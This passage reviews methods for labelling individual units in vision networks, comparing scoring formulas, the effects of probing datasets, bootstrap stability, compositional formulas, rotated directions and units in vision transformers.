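AUC fails on the broad label because it compares active pictures with inactive ones, and 9,980 of the 9,990 inactive pictures still lack that label. The ten wrong labels therefore hardly change the score, although they make up half of all the labels. MAD fails on the narrow label, which moves five active pictures into the group without the concept. That group has 9,995 members, so its average activity rises only from 0 to 0.0005.

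AUC and MAD both do better when the concept is common. If the unit were active on 1,000 of the 10,000 pictures, doubling the labels would lower AUC to 0.94 and halving them would lower MAD to 0.95. The only five of the 18 formulas that pass are correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1 and IoU, which fall clearly however rare the concept is.

Eleven of the other scoring methods fail and two are borderline. Plain accuracy fails both tests. Almost every picture lacks the concept and leaves the unit inactive, so even a poor label is right for nearly all of them.

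AUC does fall for the broad label in the example, but by less than the required 0.001. With a limit of 0.0001, the share of the vision transformer's output units on which AUC passes the extra-labels test rises from 29% to 85%. A tiny but consistent fall might be enough for someone who only wants to rank candidate labels. But Oikarinen and colleagues argue that for any fixed limit, the fall is again too small if the concept is rare enough. Real labels also contain errors, which could easily hide a difference of 0.0005.

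The formulas that pass on average do less well on the output units of the scene network, where deleting labels lowered F1 and IoU on only 57% of units, and AUPRC on 84%. For F1 and IoU, a likely cause is that the activity cut-off is very strict compared with how common the concept is. The perfectly selective tree unit in the earlier example had an IoU of 0.10, and deleting half of the tree labels would lower it only to 0.091. A stricter cut-off would make the fall even smaller, possibly too small to distinguish from random variation in which labels are deleted. IoU then behaves almost like precision, which is a concern for Network Dissection's labels on common concepts.

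Random deletions and additions are also a crude model of real mistakes, since going from "dog" to "animal" adds pictures of other animals, not random pictures. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the tests using ImageNet's category hierarchy, replacing a class with the next broader one or a broad category with its largest subclass. Scores from the five formulas still fell for more than 90% of units in both tests. With the broader labels, AUC fell for 52% of units, up from 17% with random additions, but this was still too few to pass.

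### Scores based on the strongest responses

In human studies of units, raters usually see only the pictures that activate a unit most and judge whether a label fits them. This measures only recall, since the answer doesn't depend on any other pictures. It takes less work because nobody has to label the thousands of remaining pictures, but like recall, it is biased towards broad labels.

A common compromise, especially for language models, is *top-and-random sampling*, in which half the inputs are those that activate the unit most strongly and half are random. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones. Correlation passes the extra-labels test on the full data, but with these samples it detected the extra labels for only 60% of units.

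In the example with 10,000 pictures, a random sample of 25 has only about a 2.5% chance of including one of the ten that the broad label wrongly covers. If it includes none of them, the broad label and the correct one agree on the whole sample and get the same score. In a simulation with a concept this rare, the score fell in only 2.7% of cases. Top-and-random correlation therefore behaves much like recall, even though it shares its name with the best formula in the audit.

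Oversampling strong responses does no harm if the calculation corrects for it. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, which they describe as the first human study to score correlation over all inputs. Having three raters check every picture in ImageNet's validation set for one unit and one label would cost about $600. They instead showed raters 90 pictures per unit, favouring pictures likely to affect the correlation, and gave less weight to answers about the more heavily favoured pictures. This *importance sampling* needed about a thirtieth as many pictures as uniform sampling for the same accuracy.

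Rater errors are a serious problem for rare concepts. In a trial with clear concepts such as "lizard", raters were wrong about 13% of the time. If 50 of 50,000 pictures show a concept, a rater with that error rate would correctly mark about 43 of them and wrongly mark about 6,500 others. The researchers therefore used Bayes' rule to combine two ratings per picture, starting from either an assumption that the concept is rare or an estimate from SigLIP, a model that matches pictures with text.

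The researchers applied the method to 100 random hidden units from each of two ImageNet networks, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, with labels from five automated methods. The best labels correlated with the units' activity at an average of 0.18 and 0.15 in the two networks using only the ratings, and 0.21 and 0.24 with SigLIP's estimates added. A correlation of 0.2 means that the label accounts for about 4% of the variation in activity. Rating errors probably lower these figures, but only a large correction would make the labels good predictors.

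The best method was the only one of the five designed to explain a unit's whole range of activity. Labels from Network Dissection, which was not among the five, had average correlations of only 0.12 and 0.03 in an automated check, though the researchers point out that Broden lacks many of the animal species that matter in an ImageNet network.

### Choosing among the formulas that pass

Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the formulas on units whose correct concept is known, mostly output units. They scored every unit-concept pair with each formula and measured how consistently the correct pairs scored above the incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Over ten settings, correlation averaged 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, and F1 and IoU 0.81. Precision, which fails the missing-labels test, was only slightly lower at 0.80. AUC averaged 0.77, MAD 0.70 and recall 0.67.

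The choice of candidate labels had a large effect. With only the 1,000 ImageNet classes as candidates for the vision transformer, recall scored 0.999, almost the same as correlation. Adding 400 broader categories, with a unit for each, lowered recall's score to 0.08, but correlation's only to 0.94. A list of separate classes doesn't test whether recall can distinguish a class from a broader category that contains it. A score can therefore seem reliable just because the list leaves out the labels it would wrongly favor.

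The case for AUPRC over AUC is less settled than the audit suggests. Oikarinen and colleagues connect their results to the common advice to prefer AUPRC when positive examples are rare. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reject that advice as a general rule for comparing models, arguing that AUPRC can unduly favour improvements for groups in which positive examples are more common. AUC still fails the test with extra labels, because that failure follows from arithmetic and doesn't depend on the general rule.

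But AUPRC is hard to compare across units because its chance level depends on how often a unit activates. A label unrelated to a unit gets an AUC of 0.5 for any unit. Its AUPRC is roughly the share of inputs that activate the unit, so about 0.001 for a unit active on 0.1% of inputs and 0.1 for one active on 10%. An AUPRC of 0.1 can therefore mean a strong match for the first unit and no match for the second.

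Cosine similarity has a worse flaw, even though it passes both tests and comes second on known concepts. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to the activity of every unit in the network trained on birds, cosine similarity's result on known concepts fell from 0.90 to 0.04, because units with high average activity now matched concepts that are present almost everywhere. The change means little for a hidden unit, since the next layer can cancel it by adjusting a constant. The other formulas' results did not change, and Oikarinen and colleagues recommend correlation instead. They describe passing their two tests as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable score.

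## The same units under different pictures, labels and vocabularies

Even a formula that passes every sanity test compares a unit with one set of labelled pictures. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much the choice of pictures matters. They ran Network Dissection twice on the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, once with pictures from ADE20k and once with Pascal. Both collections are part of Broden, so a unit's usual label comes from a mixture of the two.

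### Two collections of pictures

On both collections, 123 units passed the cut-off of 0.04. Of these, 60 got very different labels according to the paper's main text, or 69 according to its appendix. The discrepancy hardly matters, since "very different" is a matter of judgement. Only 24 units in the published list have exactly the same label on both collections, but many of the changes are harmless, such as "plane" becoming "airplane".

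| Unit | Label on ADE20k | IoU | Label on Pascal | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | car | 0.218 | car | 0.156 |
| 9 | plant | 0.082 | potted plant | 0.194 |
| 386 | autobus | 0.067 | bus | 0.200 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | TV | 0.086 |

Seven of the 123 units matched pool tables best on ADE20k. On Pascal, the same seven matched airplanes, ceilings, horses, food, birds, motorbikes and TVs. The network is unlikely to have seven units for pool tables. Perhaps a pool table is the closest thing in ADE20k to several different patterns that these units respond to.

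A unit's label can change even when its score is high. Unit 446's score for "pool table" was almost five times the cut-off, and its label still changed. Which of two units scores higher for a concept can also change. On Pascal, unit 257 scored 0.279 for buses and unit 386 scored 0.200. On ADE20k, unit 386 scored 0.067 for buses, while unit 257 scored at most 0.042, the score for its best label, "tent".

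Polysemantic units might explain such changes, since the label of a unit that responds to both pool tables and horses would depend on the pictures used. Ramaswamy and colleagues reject this because only 7 of the 69 units scored above 0.04 for both of their labels. That argument is weaker than it looks, because a unit can respond to a concept and still score low if the concept is rare. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures but only 0.5% of ADE20k's. If dogs fill an average of 4% of the ADE20k pictures they appear in, they cover 0.02% of all ADE20k pixels. A unit active on 0.5% of pixels then couldn't score above 0.04 for "dog", even if it responded to every dog in ADE20k.

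They advise choosing probing pictures that resemble the training pictures. To measure the resemblance, they retrained only the network's final layer to reproduce its original scene predictions on each collection. The retrained layer reproduced 75.7% of predictions on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal, so ADE20k is probably the closer match.

The advice makes sense for predicting what a unit will do in normal use, but unusual pictures can be more helpful for finding out what the unit detects. ADE20k's bedroom pictures show the whole room, with beds, lamps and bedside tables together. Pascal's tend to show a person or an animal on a bed and little else, which makes it easier to tell a bed unit from a lamp unit.

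### Resampling the same collection

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, study a smaller change, from one sample of pictures to another from the same source. They use the *bootstrap*, a standard statistical method that treats the available sample as a stand-in for the source:

1. Draw a new dataset of the same size from the probing dataset, with replacement, so that some pictures appear several times and others not at all.
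2. Run the labelling method on the new dataset and record the winning concept.
3. Repeat this 100 times and count how often each concept wins.
4. Starting with the most frequent winner, collect concepts until together they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs. These form the unit's *prediction set*.

They applied this to Network Dissection and to CLIP-Dissect, which replaces the human labels with the outputs of another network. The three networks were a ResNet-50, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-Base, a more recent convolutional design. Network Dissection needs a grid of activity, so they arranged the activity for the transformer's picture patches into a grid.

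| Network | Method | How often the top label won | Labels needed to cover 90% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Network Dissection | 79.2% | 2.08 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 3.11 |
| ViT-B/16 | Network Dissection | 91.3% | 1.34 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP-Dissect | 51.2% | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | Network Dissection | 27.8% | 6.99 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | CLIP-Dissect | 53.7% | 5.61 |

On ConvNeXt-Base, Network Dissection gave a typical unit its most frequent label in little more than a quarter of the runs. Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection is more stable on the ResNet because it uses the location of the activity. But it also uses location on ConvNeXt-Base, so some other factor must affect its stability there.

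The vision transformer has the most stable labels, but they may not describe its units well. In the automated check described earlier, Network Dissection's labels predicted the activity of a vision transformer's units even worse than they did for a ResNet-50. The two studies may have used different layers, but a label can clearly score highest in every run and still predict very little of a unit's activity.

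Labels also depend on the number of pictures. When Yan and colleagues ran CLIP-Dissect on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 pictures, one ResNet-50 unit received the labels "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage", and another received "python", "reptiles" and "sculpture". Yan and colleagues judge from a few examples that the labels became more accurate with more pictures.

The bootstrap is fast enough to use routinely. With CLIP-Dissect, 100 runs added only about 30% to the computing time, because the networks need to process each picture only once.

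### What the guarantees cover

Yan and colleagues also prove two guarantees. The first concerns the gap between a concept's measured score and its true score, the one that an unlimited supply of similar pictures would give. If the pictures are an independent random sample and the list C of candidate concepts is finite, then with probability at least 1 − δ every measured score is within r of the true one. When the score is plain accuracy,

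r = √( ln(2|C| / δ) / 2n )

where |C| is the number of concepts and n the number of pictures. The true score of the winning concept is then at most 2r below that of the best concept. For IoU, n counts only the inputs on which the unit is active or the concept is present.

For Broden's 1,197 concepts and δ = 0.05, it takes about 13,500 such inputs to bring 2r down to 0.04, which is equal to Network Dissection's cut-off. Counting pixels instead of pictures doesn't solve the problem, because neighbouring pixels are far from independent. So for most concepts the guarantee is too loose to support a label with a score of 0.05 or 0.10. Real errors may well be much smaller than this worst case.

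The second guarantee is a lower bound on the probability that the prediction set contains the right concept. It assumes that the right concept is on the list and that its true score exceeds every other by some margin. Let p be the chance that a single run picks a wrong concept. If the set covers k of the K runs, the bound is the probability that no more than K − k − 1 runs pick a wrong concept. With 95 of 100 runs covered, this gives 99.7% for p = 0.01, but only about 2% for p = 0.1. The bound is looser than necessary, because a set covering 95 runs can miss the right concept only if at least 95 runs pick a wrong one.

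A bigger problem is that the proof assumes the runs are independent, when they all reuse the same original pictures. If those pictures happen to be misleading, most of the runs can go wrong together. The "right" concept here is also only the one that would score highest given unlimited pictures from the same source, so resampling ADE20k would hardly have revealed that unit 239 gets the label "horse" on Pascal.

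### Formulas in place of single words

Some of the trouble may come from limiting each unit's label to a single word. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, also allow logical formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". A formula outlines a region of a picture just as a single concept does, so its IoU with the unit's activity is defined the same way.

There are too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas use a *beam search*. It starts with the ten best single concepts. At each step, it extends the ten current formulas with every concept on the list, using AND, OR and NOT, and keeps the ten results with the highest IoU.

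They applied the method to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, with ADE20k as the probing dataset. The average IoU was 0.059 for single concepts, as in ordinary Network Dissection, and 0.099 for formulas with up to ten concepts. Longer formulas brought little further improvement.

For one unit, the best single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula with three concepts reached 0.12, and one with ten reached 0.17. The ten-concept formula combined pitches, baseball fields and several kinds of court, and excluded football fields and railings. "Sports field" would be a much better label than "bullring".

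Mu and Andreas inspected the formulas of 128 random units and judged that 31% of the units were polysemantic. They sorted the other 88 into three groups:

- 50 units whose formulas combined words with related meanings, such as kinds of tower
- 28 whose words were unrelated but whose pictures had something in common
- 10 that detected a narrower version of a labelled concept, such as water that isn't blue

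It can be hard to judge whether a unit belongs in the second group. Mu and Andreas concluded that the unit with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" detects vertical rails, for which Broden has no label, although the formula makes the unit look clearly polysemantic. Some of the 31% could also detect a common pattern that nobody spotted.

### The same search in a text model

Mu and Andreas also tested a network for *natural language inference*, the task of determining whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. They probed the last hidden layer of this network, a recurrent one from before the transformer era, with 10,000 sentence pairs. The concepts were parts of speech, the 2,000 most common words and several degrees of overlap between the two sentences. An extra operator extended a word to its five nearest neighbours in meaning.

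Many units followed crude rules. One became active when the premise contained "man" and the hypothesis did not, and it made the network more likely to answer "contradiction". Another responded to sentence pairs with many words in common.

One of the highest scores, an IoU of 0.586, belonged to a unit that Mu and Andreas call "unclear". Its formula required a noun in the premise and did not allow "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" in certain places. Almost any sentence pair meets those conditions. A formula that fits nearly everything will score about 0.6 on any unit that is active for about 60% of inputs, and it provides almost no information about the unit.

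Mu and Andreas then asked whether networks perform better when the active units are easy to explain. They compared each unit's IoU with the whole network's accuracy on the inputs that activated that unit. The scene network tended to be more accurate when units with higher IoU were active (a correlation of 0.31, using formulas of up to ten concepts), while the text network tended to be less accurate (−0.60, using formulas of up to three).

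They attribute the difference to the concepts available for labelling units. Objects are useful for recognising scenes, but single words are a poor guide to whether one sentence implies another. A text unit that a short formula explains well is therefore likely to be following a shortcut. This seems right to me, and it means that a high score is not evidence of a good network. But the correlations don't show that the units caused the correct or incorrect answers. Units that respond to clearly visible objects may just be active on easier pictures.

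### Better description or overfitting

Allowing longer formulas can only raise the best achievable IoU or leave it the same, because the shorter ones remain available. A higher IoU may not mean that the formula describes the unit better. One worry is that the search overfits to the probing pictures. Each step tries about 33,000 extensions of the current formulas, so some will fit those pictures by luck.

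Yan and colleagues' first guarantee gives a rough idea of the size of this problem. The number of pictures it requires grows slowly, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. There are at most about 5 × 10³⁴ ways to build a formula of ten concepts from the 1,105 in ADE20k, but the guarantee would need only about eight times as many pictures as for single concepts. That is manageable for a common concept such as "tree", but not for "bullring" or "badminton court". A direct check would be to find each formula on half of the pictures and score it on the other half.

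Some evidence also suggests that the formulas hold beyond the probing data. Mu and Andreas used the formulas to alter inputs, by pasting a patch into a picture or adding a word to a sentence, and report that the predictions changed as expected.

The other worry remains even with unlimited pictures. When the search adds a concept with OR, the IoU rises if the ratio of active to inactive pixels in the newly covered area exceeds the current IoU. If the IoU is 0.06, the unit needs to be active on only about 6% of the new pixels for the IoU to rise.

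Suppose a unit is active on 0.5% of all pixels, and its label also covers 0.5%, with an IoU of 0.06. The unit is then active on 11.3% of the labelled area. Adding a second concept of the same size that doesn't overlap the first, and on which the unit is active over 8% of its area, raises the IoU to 0.069 but lowers the active share of the labelled area to 9.7%. The two-concept formula covers more of the unit's activity, but it is a weaker sign that the unit will be active.

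The two parts of this trade-off have names in La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*. *Detection accuracy* is precision measured in pixels, the share of the labelled area on which the unit is active. *Activation coverage* is recall, the share of the unit's active area that the label covers. Together they determine the IoU:

1 / IoU = 1 / (detection accuracy) + 1 / (activation coverage) − 1

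If IoU rises with formula length while detection accuracy falls, the longer formula scores higher only because it covers a larger area. IoU alone can't show whether this has happened.

### Lower ranges of activity

Network Dissection uses only the top 0.5% of a unit's activity, as does Mu and Andreas's image experiment. *Clustered compositional explanations*, which La Rosa and Gilpin developed earlier with Roberto Capobianco, also cover lower activity. A clustering algorithm divides the unit's activity into five ranges, and a beam search finds a separate formula for each range.

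The table uses ADE20k's human labels and formulas of up to three concepts, and gives averages for the 512 units of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes.

| Range of activity | IoU | Activation coverage | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.219 | 0.352 | 0.369 |
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.322 | 0.184 |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.276 | 0.148 |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.226 | 0.139 |
| 5 (highest) | 0.070 | 0.183 | 0.137 |

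The formulas fit the lowest range best by every measure in the table. Yet La Rosa and Gilpin warn that explanations there are often uninformative, because the search returns a default such as "building" when nothing matches. Chance alone could produce these scores. If the lowest range covered 37% of the pixels and an unrelated label covered 35%, we would expect almost exactly the scores in the table's first row.

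In the highest range, the formulas cover only 18% of the activity, even with three concepts. The units reach that range on only 14% of the area the formulas describe. The average formula is therefore a poor summary of even a unit's strongest responses, though the best formulas are much better.

### Labels without human annotators

All of these methods need people to outline concepts in thousands of pictures. CLIP-Dissect, which Oikarinen and Weng introduced in 2023, avoids this by using CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions that can estimate how well any text fits any picture. CLIP-Dissect runs the probing pictures through both CLIP and the network under study. For every word in its vocabulary, it compares CLIP's estimates with the unit's activity on the same pictures, then labels the unit with the word that matches best.

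The comparison builds on a formula called weighted pointwise mutual information. In the version that Yan and colleagues give, a word's score is the average of

ln c(x) − λ ln c̄

over the pictures x that activate the unit. Here c(x) is the estimated probability that the word fits picture x, c̄ is the average of that probability over all pictures, and λ sets the penalty for words that fit everything. Suppose λ is 1. If "painting" has a probability of 0.4 on every active picture and 0.1 on average, it scores 1.39. If "indoors" has 0.9 and 0.8, it scores only 0.12.

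CLIP-Dissect can search a vocabulary of 20,000 English words, but it matches whole pictures, so it can't use where a unit is active to separate concepts that always appear together. In Yan and colleagues' ResNet-50, it sometimes found a concept that Network Dissection had missed, such as "birding". It also produced labels like "fostering" and "bibliographic", for which it's hard to say what would count as a correct response.

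La Rosa and Gilpin keep the outlines but have a network draw them. The user supplies a list of concepts, and an *open-vocabulary segmentation model* labels every pixel with one of them. The beam search then works as before. They mainly use CAT-Seg, but also test several other models, including OpenSeed. For comparison, they include Mask2Former, which recognises only a fixed set of concepts.

On ADE20k, replacing the human outlines with CAT-Seg's changes the average scores only a little. In the highest range, IoU rises from 0.070 to 0.079 and detection accuracy from 0.137 to 0.139. The difference looks larger on the Pascal pictures from 2012. The next table compares the same 50 units of the scene-trained ResNet-18 on the same pictures, so only the source of the outlines changes.

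| Source of the outlines | IoU, lowest range | Detection accuracy, lowest range | IoU, highest range | Detection accuracy, highest range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.077 | 0.362 | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| Mask2Former | 0.193 | 0.385 | 0.084 | 0.114 |
| CAT-Seg | 0.189 | 0.377 | 0.051 | 0.058 |
| OpenSeed | 0.276 | 0.370 | 0.057 | 0.070 |

In the lowest range, IoU is 3.6 times as high with OpenSeed as with human outlines, while detection accuracy barely changes. The whole difference comes from activation coverage, which rises from 0.090 to 0.522, probably because people outlined a limited set of objects and left everything else as background, while OpenSeed had to label every pixel. The units are the same in both cases, so the rise in IoU gives no information about them.

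If a label has nothing to do with a unit, its detection accuracy equals the share of pixels in that range of activity, whatever the label is. Detection accuracy can therefore be stable without being the more reliable measure. For this network, it stays between 0.35 and 0.39 in the lowest range across seven sets of labels and every source of outlines, as expected if the labels there are mostly arbitrary. In the highest range, where labels are more informative, CAT-Seg's outlines cut detection accuracy by almost half.

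Explanations can also differ when the averages are similar. On ADE20k, the formulas from human and CAT-Seg outlines share 86% of their concepts in the lowest range but only 56% in the highest. Some differences are minor, such as "CD player" and "video player" for what is probably the same kind of object. Others are errors by the segmentation model, which often labels vertical tanks as arcade machines. In other cases, neither list contains a word for the pattern the unit responds to.

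La Rosa and Gilpin suggest fixing such gaps by adding concepts. One unit had the formula "trade name, brand name, brand, marque", although it seemed to respond to shops and shop windows. When they added those concepts, the search selected them and the IoU rose. They argue that this is safe because the search won't select an added concept that doesn't match. I'm less sure, because each addition gives the search another chance to find a match by luck. It can also change the outlines of the old concepts, because the segmentation model must divide the pixels among more concepts.

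Their strongest case for new labels is a ResNet-50 trained to recognise bird species. There were no suitable human outlines for the bird pictures, so they also probed this network with ADE20k's labelled scenes. Some units matched "pool table" with an IoU of up to 0.328, which shows how well a unit can score on a concept unrelated to its task. Because the comparison changes the pictures as well as the labels, it can't show that machine outlines are better than human ones.

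A hundred people also rated explanations from 1 to 5. For the bird network, relevance averaged 4.30 with CAT-Seg and a list of bird concepts, 2.59 with Mask2Former and 1.51 with ADE20k's labels. But Mask2Former scored highest on whether the concepts appeared in the active regions, with 3.83 against 3.32 for CAT-Seg. Its labels were often as general as "bird" or "animal", which fit almost any picture of a bird. In the highest range, those labels covered 67% of the units' activity, but the units were that active on only 3% of the area the labels described.

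## Single units against other directions, from convolutional channels to vision transformers

Tests with new pictures, new labels or longer formulas still score single units. But any weighted sum of the activities of a layer's units can also be compared with a concept. Each such sum corresponds to a *direction* in the space of the layer's activity, and a single unit is the special case with one weight of 1 and the rest 0. There is little reason to label single units unless they match concepts better than other directions do.

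In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy and colleagues (2013) doubted that single units are more meaningful than other directions. They found "no distinction between individual high level units and random linear combinations" of units, in a sentence that Bau and colleagues quote. If that is right, the label on a lamp unit could still be accurate, but countless other directions would have equally good labels, and choosing to study that unit would be arbitrary.

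### A random rotation of one layer

Bau and colleagues tested this on the last convolutional layer (conv5) of the AlexNet trained on scenes. At each location, the layer outputs a list of 256 numbers, f(x). They multiplied this list by a random orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates the 256-dimensional space without stretching it. They then ran Network Dissection on the 256 numbers in Qf(x) as if each were a unit.

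The number of unique detectors fell by 80% after the rotation, even though the rotation loses no information. Multiplying by Qᵀ undoes it, and the rest of the network then gives exactly the same answers. If random directions matched concepts as well as units do, the particular concepts might change, but their number should stay about the same. MIT CSAIL's results page lists a version of this layer with 61 unique detectors, and an 80% fall would leave about 12.

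They also tried partial rotations Q^α, where α = 0 leaves the layer unchanged and α = 1 gives the full rotation. A rotation in 256 dimensions consists of separate turns in 128 planes, and Q^α makes each turn by the fraction α of its full angle. The number of unique detectors fell as the rotation grew, as one would expect if the concepts lie near the original axes.

The 80% fall is in the number of concepts above the IoU cut-off of 0.04, not in the scores. A unit whose IoU slipped from 0.05 to 0.035 would drop out of the count just like one whose IoU fell to zero. The remaining detectors may not be very meaningful either, since Network Dissection also finds some in a network that has barely begun training.

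### Why random directions are weak rivals

In 256 dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to almost any other direction. Its cosine with any given direction (1 if the two coincide, 0 if they are at right angles) is typically about 1/√256, or 0.06.

If the network represents lamps along a direction exactly halfway between two units, neither unit is a pure lamp detector, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with the lamp direction. The best of 256 randomly rotated axes would typically reach only about 0.19. The two units would therefore score much higher than the random axes but lower than the direction between them.

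The experiment is therefore good evidence against the claim about random directions, at least for this layer and this score. It also fits the idea of a privileged basis, because conv5 applies its nonlinear function to each unit separately. But it cannot show that units are the best directions, and Bau and colleagues do not claim that they are. They note that a concept often matches a combination of several units, and they use their score to measure how far the concepts in a layer happen to line up with single units.

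A well-chosen rotation can even make a layer easier to understand. In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) insert an orthogonal matrix and its inverse into a trained network, which leaves the output unchanged. They then adjust the matrix so that groups of the new axes capture the activity that contributes most to a prediction. In one VGG-16 example, the evidence for "basketball" splits into four parts that roughly correspond to the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

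This rotation preserves the network's outputs just as the random one does, so the loss of concept alignment in the 2017 experiment came from the randomness of the rotation. But each group can span several axes, so the groups don't replace units one for one.

### Batch normalisation and other training choices

How well the axes match concepts also depends on training. Bau and colleagues retrained the scene AlexNet with *batch normalisation*, which rescales each unit's activity during training to a standard mean and spread. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%, but the network had significantly fewer detectors. They suspect that batch normalisation "whitens" the activity and lets the axes rotate easily during training, much as the random matrix rotated them.

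They did not test this explanation, and there are reasons to doubt it. Full whitening would remove the correlations between units, whereas batch normalisation only rescales each unit separately. The nonlinear function still acts on single units afterwards, so the original axes still differ from other directions. ResNet-152 also uses batch normalisation throughout, and it had the most unique detectors of any network in the same paper. The AlexNet result is therefore probably not a general effect of batch normalisation.

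Removing *dropout*, which switches off random units during training, had a milder effect, leaving AlexNet with more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, studied dropout with a different measure, the similarity between the pictures that activate a unit most. Dropout made the units of a VGG-13 clearer but more redundant, and it hardly affected two ResNets.

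They had more success with a penalty on the sum of the units' absolute activities, which improved every measure they used. This penalty depends on the choice of axes. A feature with activity 1 on one unit and 0 on another adds 1 to the penalty, but if a 45-degree rotation spreads it evenly over both, each unit has activity 0.71 and the feature adds 1.41. The penalty therefore favors representing the feature with a single unit, which a penalty on the sum of squares would not do.

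### Directions found by searching for concepts

Directions found by search are a stronger comparison for single units. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) uses labels to find them. According to Dreyer and colleagues, it learns a set of weights on the units' activations that detects a specific concept.

Such a search can put all the weight on one unit, so if it works properly, its best combination does at least as well as the best single unit on the pictures used to find it. Testing whether the combination is really better requires new pictures, because fitting 256 weights leaves much more room for overfitting than choosing among 256 units. A combination that succeeds on new pictures shows that the layer contains the information, but not that later layers combine the units in that way.

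Evidence from people supports the same conclusion, though Dreyer and colleagues describe it cautiously. They cite a 2024 study by Colin and colleagues, *Local vs distributed representations*, for the view that directions "might be less prone" than units to redundancy and to having unrelated meanings.

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, look for directions without labels, and they argue that each concept needs two. In their model, the activity at one location is

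x = Sα + Dβ + c

Each column of S is the *encoding direction* of a concept, which the network adds to its activity to write that concept, and α holds the strength of each concept. D and β describe everything else in the activity, and c is a constant. Reading a concept means taking a weighted sum wᵀx, where w is the *decoding direction*.

The encoding and decoding directions for a concept can differ even in a layer with two units. Suppose that a lamp of strength α adds α to the first unit only, and a bright window of strength β adds β to both. The activities are then α + β and β. Only the first unit responds to lamps, but it also responds to windows, which lowers its IoU with "lamp". Subtracting the second activity from the first gives α, so the decoding direction for lamps is (1, −1), while the encoding direction is (1, 0).

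IoU measures only how well activation along a direction detects a concept. Freiesleben's second condition, that changing the part should change the concept's role in the predictions, is about intervention. Scoring a unit and then switching it off uses the same direction for detection and intervention. In the example, the first unit is a mediocre lamp detector but exactly the right place to intervene.

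Doumanoglou and colleagues find decoding directions by clustering the activity at single locations so that each location belongs to only a few clusters. They also adjust the search so that the network's prediction tends to be uncertain on inputs where the detectors are undecided. They then label the directions with Network Dissection.

They report that the directions often score substantially better on interpretability measures than those from principal component analysis (PCA) and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), two standard ways of breaking activity down into parts. But PCA and NMF also produce directions, so this comparison does not show that the new directions score better than the layer's own units.

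Learned detectors and single units also need the same threshold rule for their IoU scores to be comparable. Each learned detector has its own threshold, while Network Dissection sets each unit's threshold so that the unit is active on 0.5% of locations. That rule limited the perfect tree unit in the earlier example to an IoU of 0.10. A perfect learned detector can be active on all the trees and score 1, a difference due entirely to the threshold.

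### What counts as a unit in a vision transformer

The channel is an obvious candidate for a unit in a convolutional network, but a *vision transformer* (ViT), which applies the transformer design to images, has several candidates.

A typical ViT cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch becomes a *token*, a list of 768 numbers in the base-size model. One extra token, the class token, gathers information about the whole picture. Twelve successive blocks then update the tokens. In each block, an attention step moves information between tokens. A feed-forward part (MLP) then processes each token separately, expanding its 768 numbers to 3,072, applying a nonlinear function to each, and projecting the result back to 768. The block adds these to the token's running total, the residual stream.

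| Candidate unit | Number per token | Does a nonlinear function act on each one separately? |
|---|---|---|
| MLP neuron | 3,072 | yes |
| Coordinate of the MLP's output | 768 | no |
| Coordinate of the residual stream | 768 | no |
| SAE feature | set by the researcher | yes, within the SAE |

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network that reconstructs a layer's activity from a few active features. Each feature corresponds to a learned direction in the layer.

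Of the three candidates in the ViT, only MLP neurons form a privileged basis. A high score for a single coordinate in the other two may still be correct, but the architecture gives no reason to expect one.

The word "neuron" can hide this difference. *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková et al., 2025) labels the "768 output neurons" of the last MLP layer in each block. Because 768 is the width of the MLP's output, not of its hidden layer, these are almost certainly coordinates after the projection.

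Such coordinates can also be negative, unlike a convolutional channel after the usual nonlinear function. *VisionLogic* (2025), a study of visual concepts in a ResNet and a ViT, uses detectors that specify both the unit and the sign. A score based on the top 0.5% of activity reflects only the positive end. It would count a coordinate that is strongly positive for lamps and strongly negative for grass as a lamp unit, and would miss the response to grass.

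### Turning patch tokens into a map

Computing IoU requires a map of where a unit is active. For a ViT, one can take the same coordinate from all 196 patch tokens, leaving out the class token, and arrange the values in a 14 by 14 grid. The rest of the method is the same as for a convolutional channel. Yan and colleagues used this kind of grid when they tested the stability of labels. In *Beyond Scalars*, Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2024) also treat both a ViT's tokens and the positions in a convolutional layer as parts of an image that can be analysed separately.

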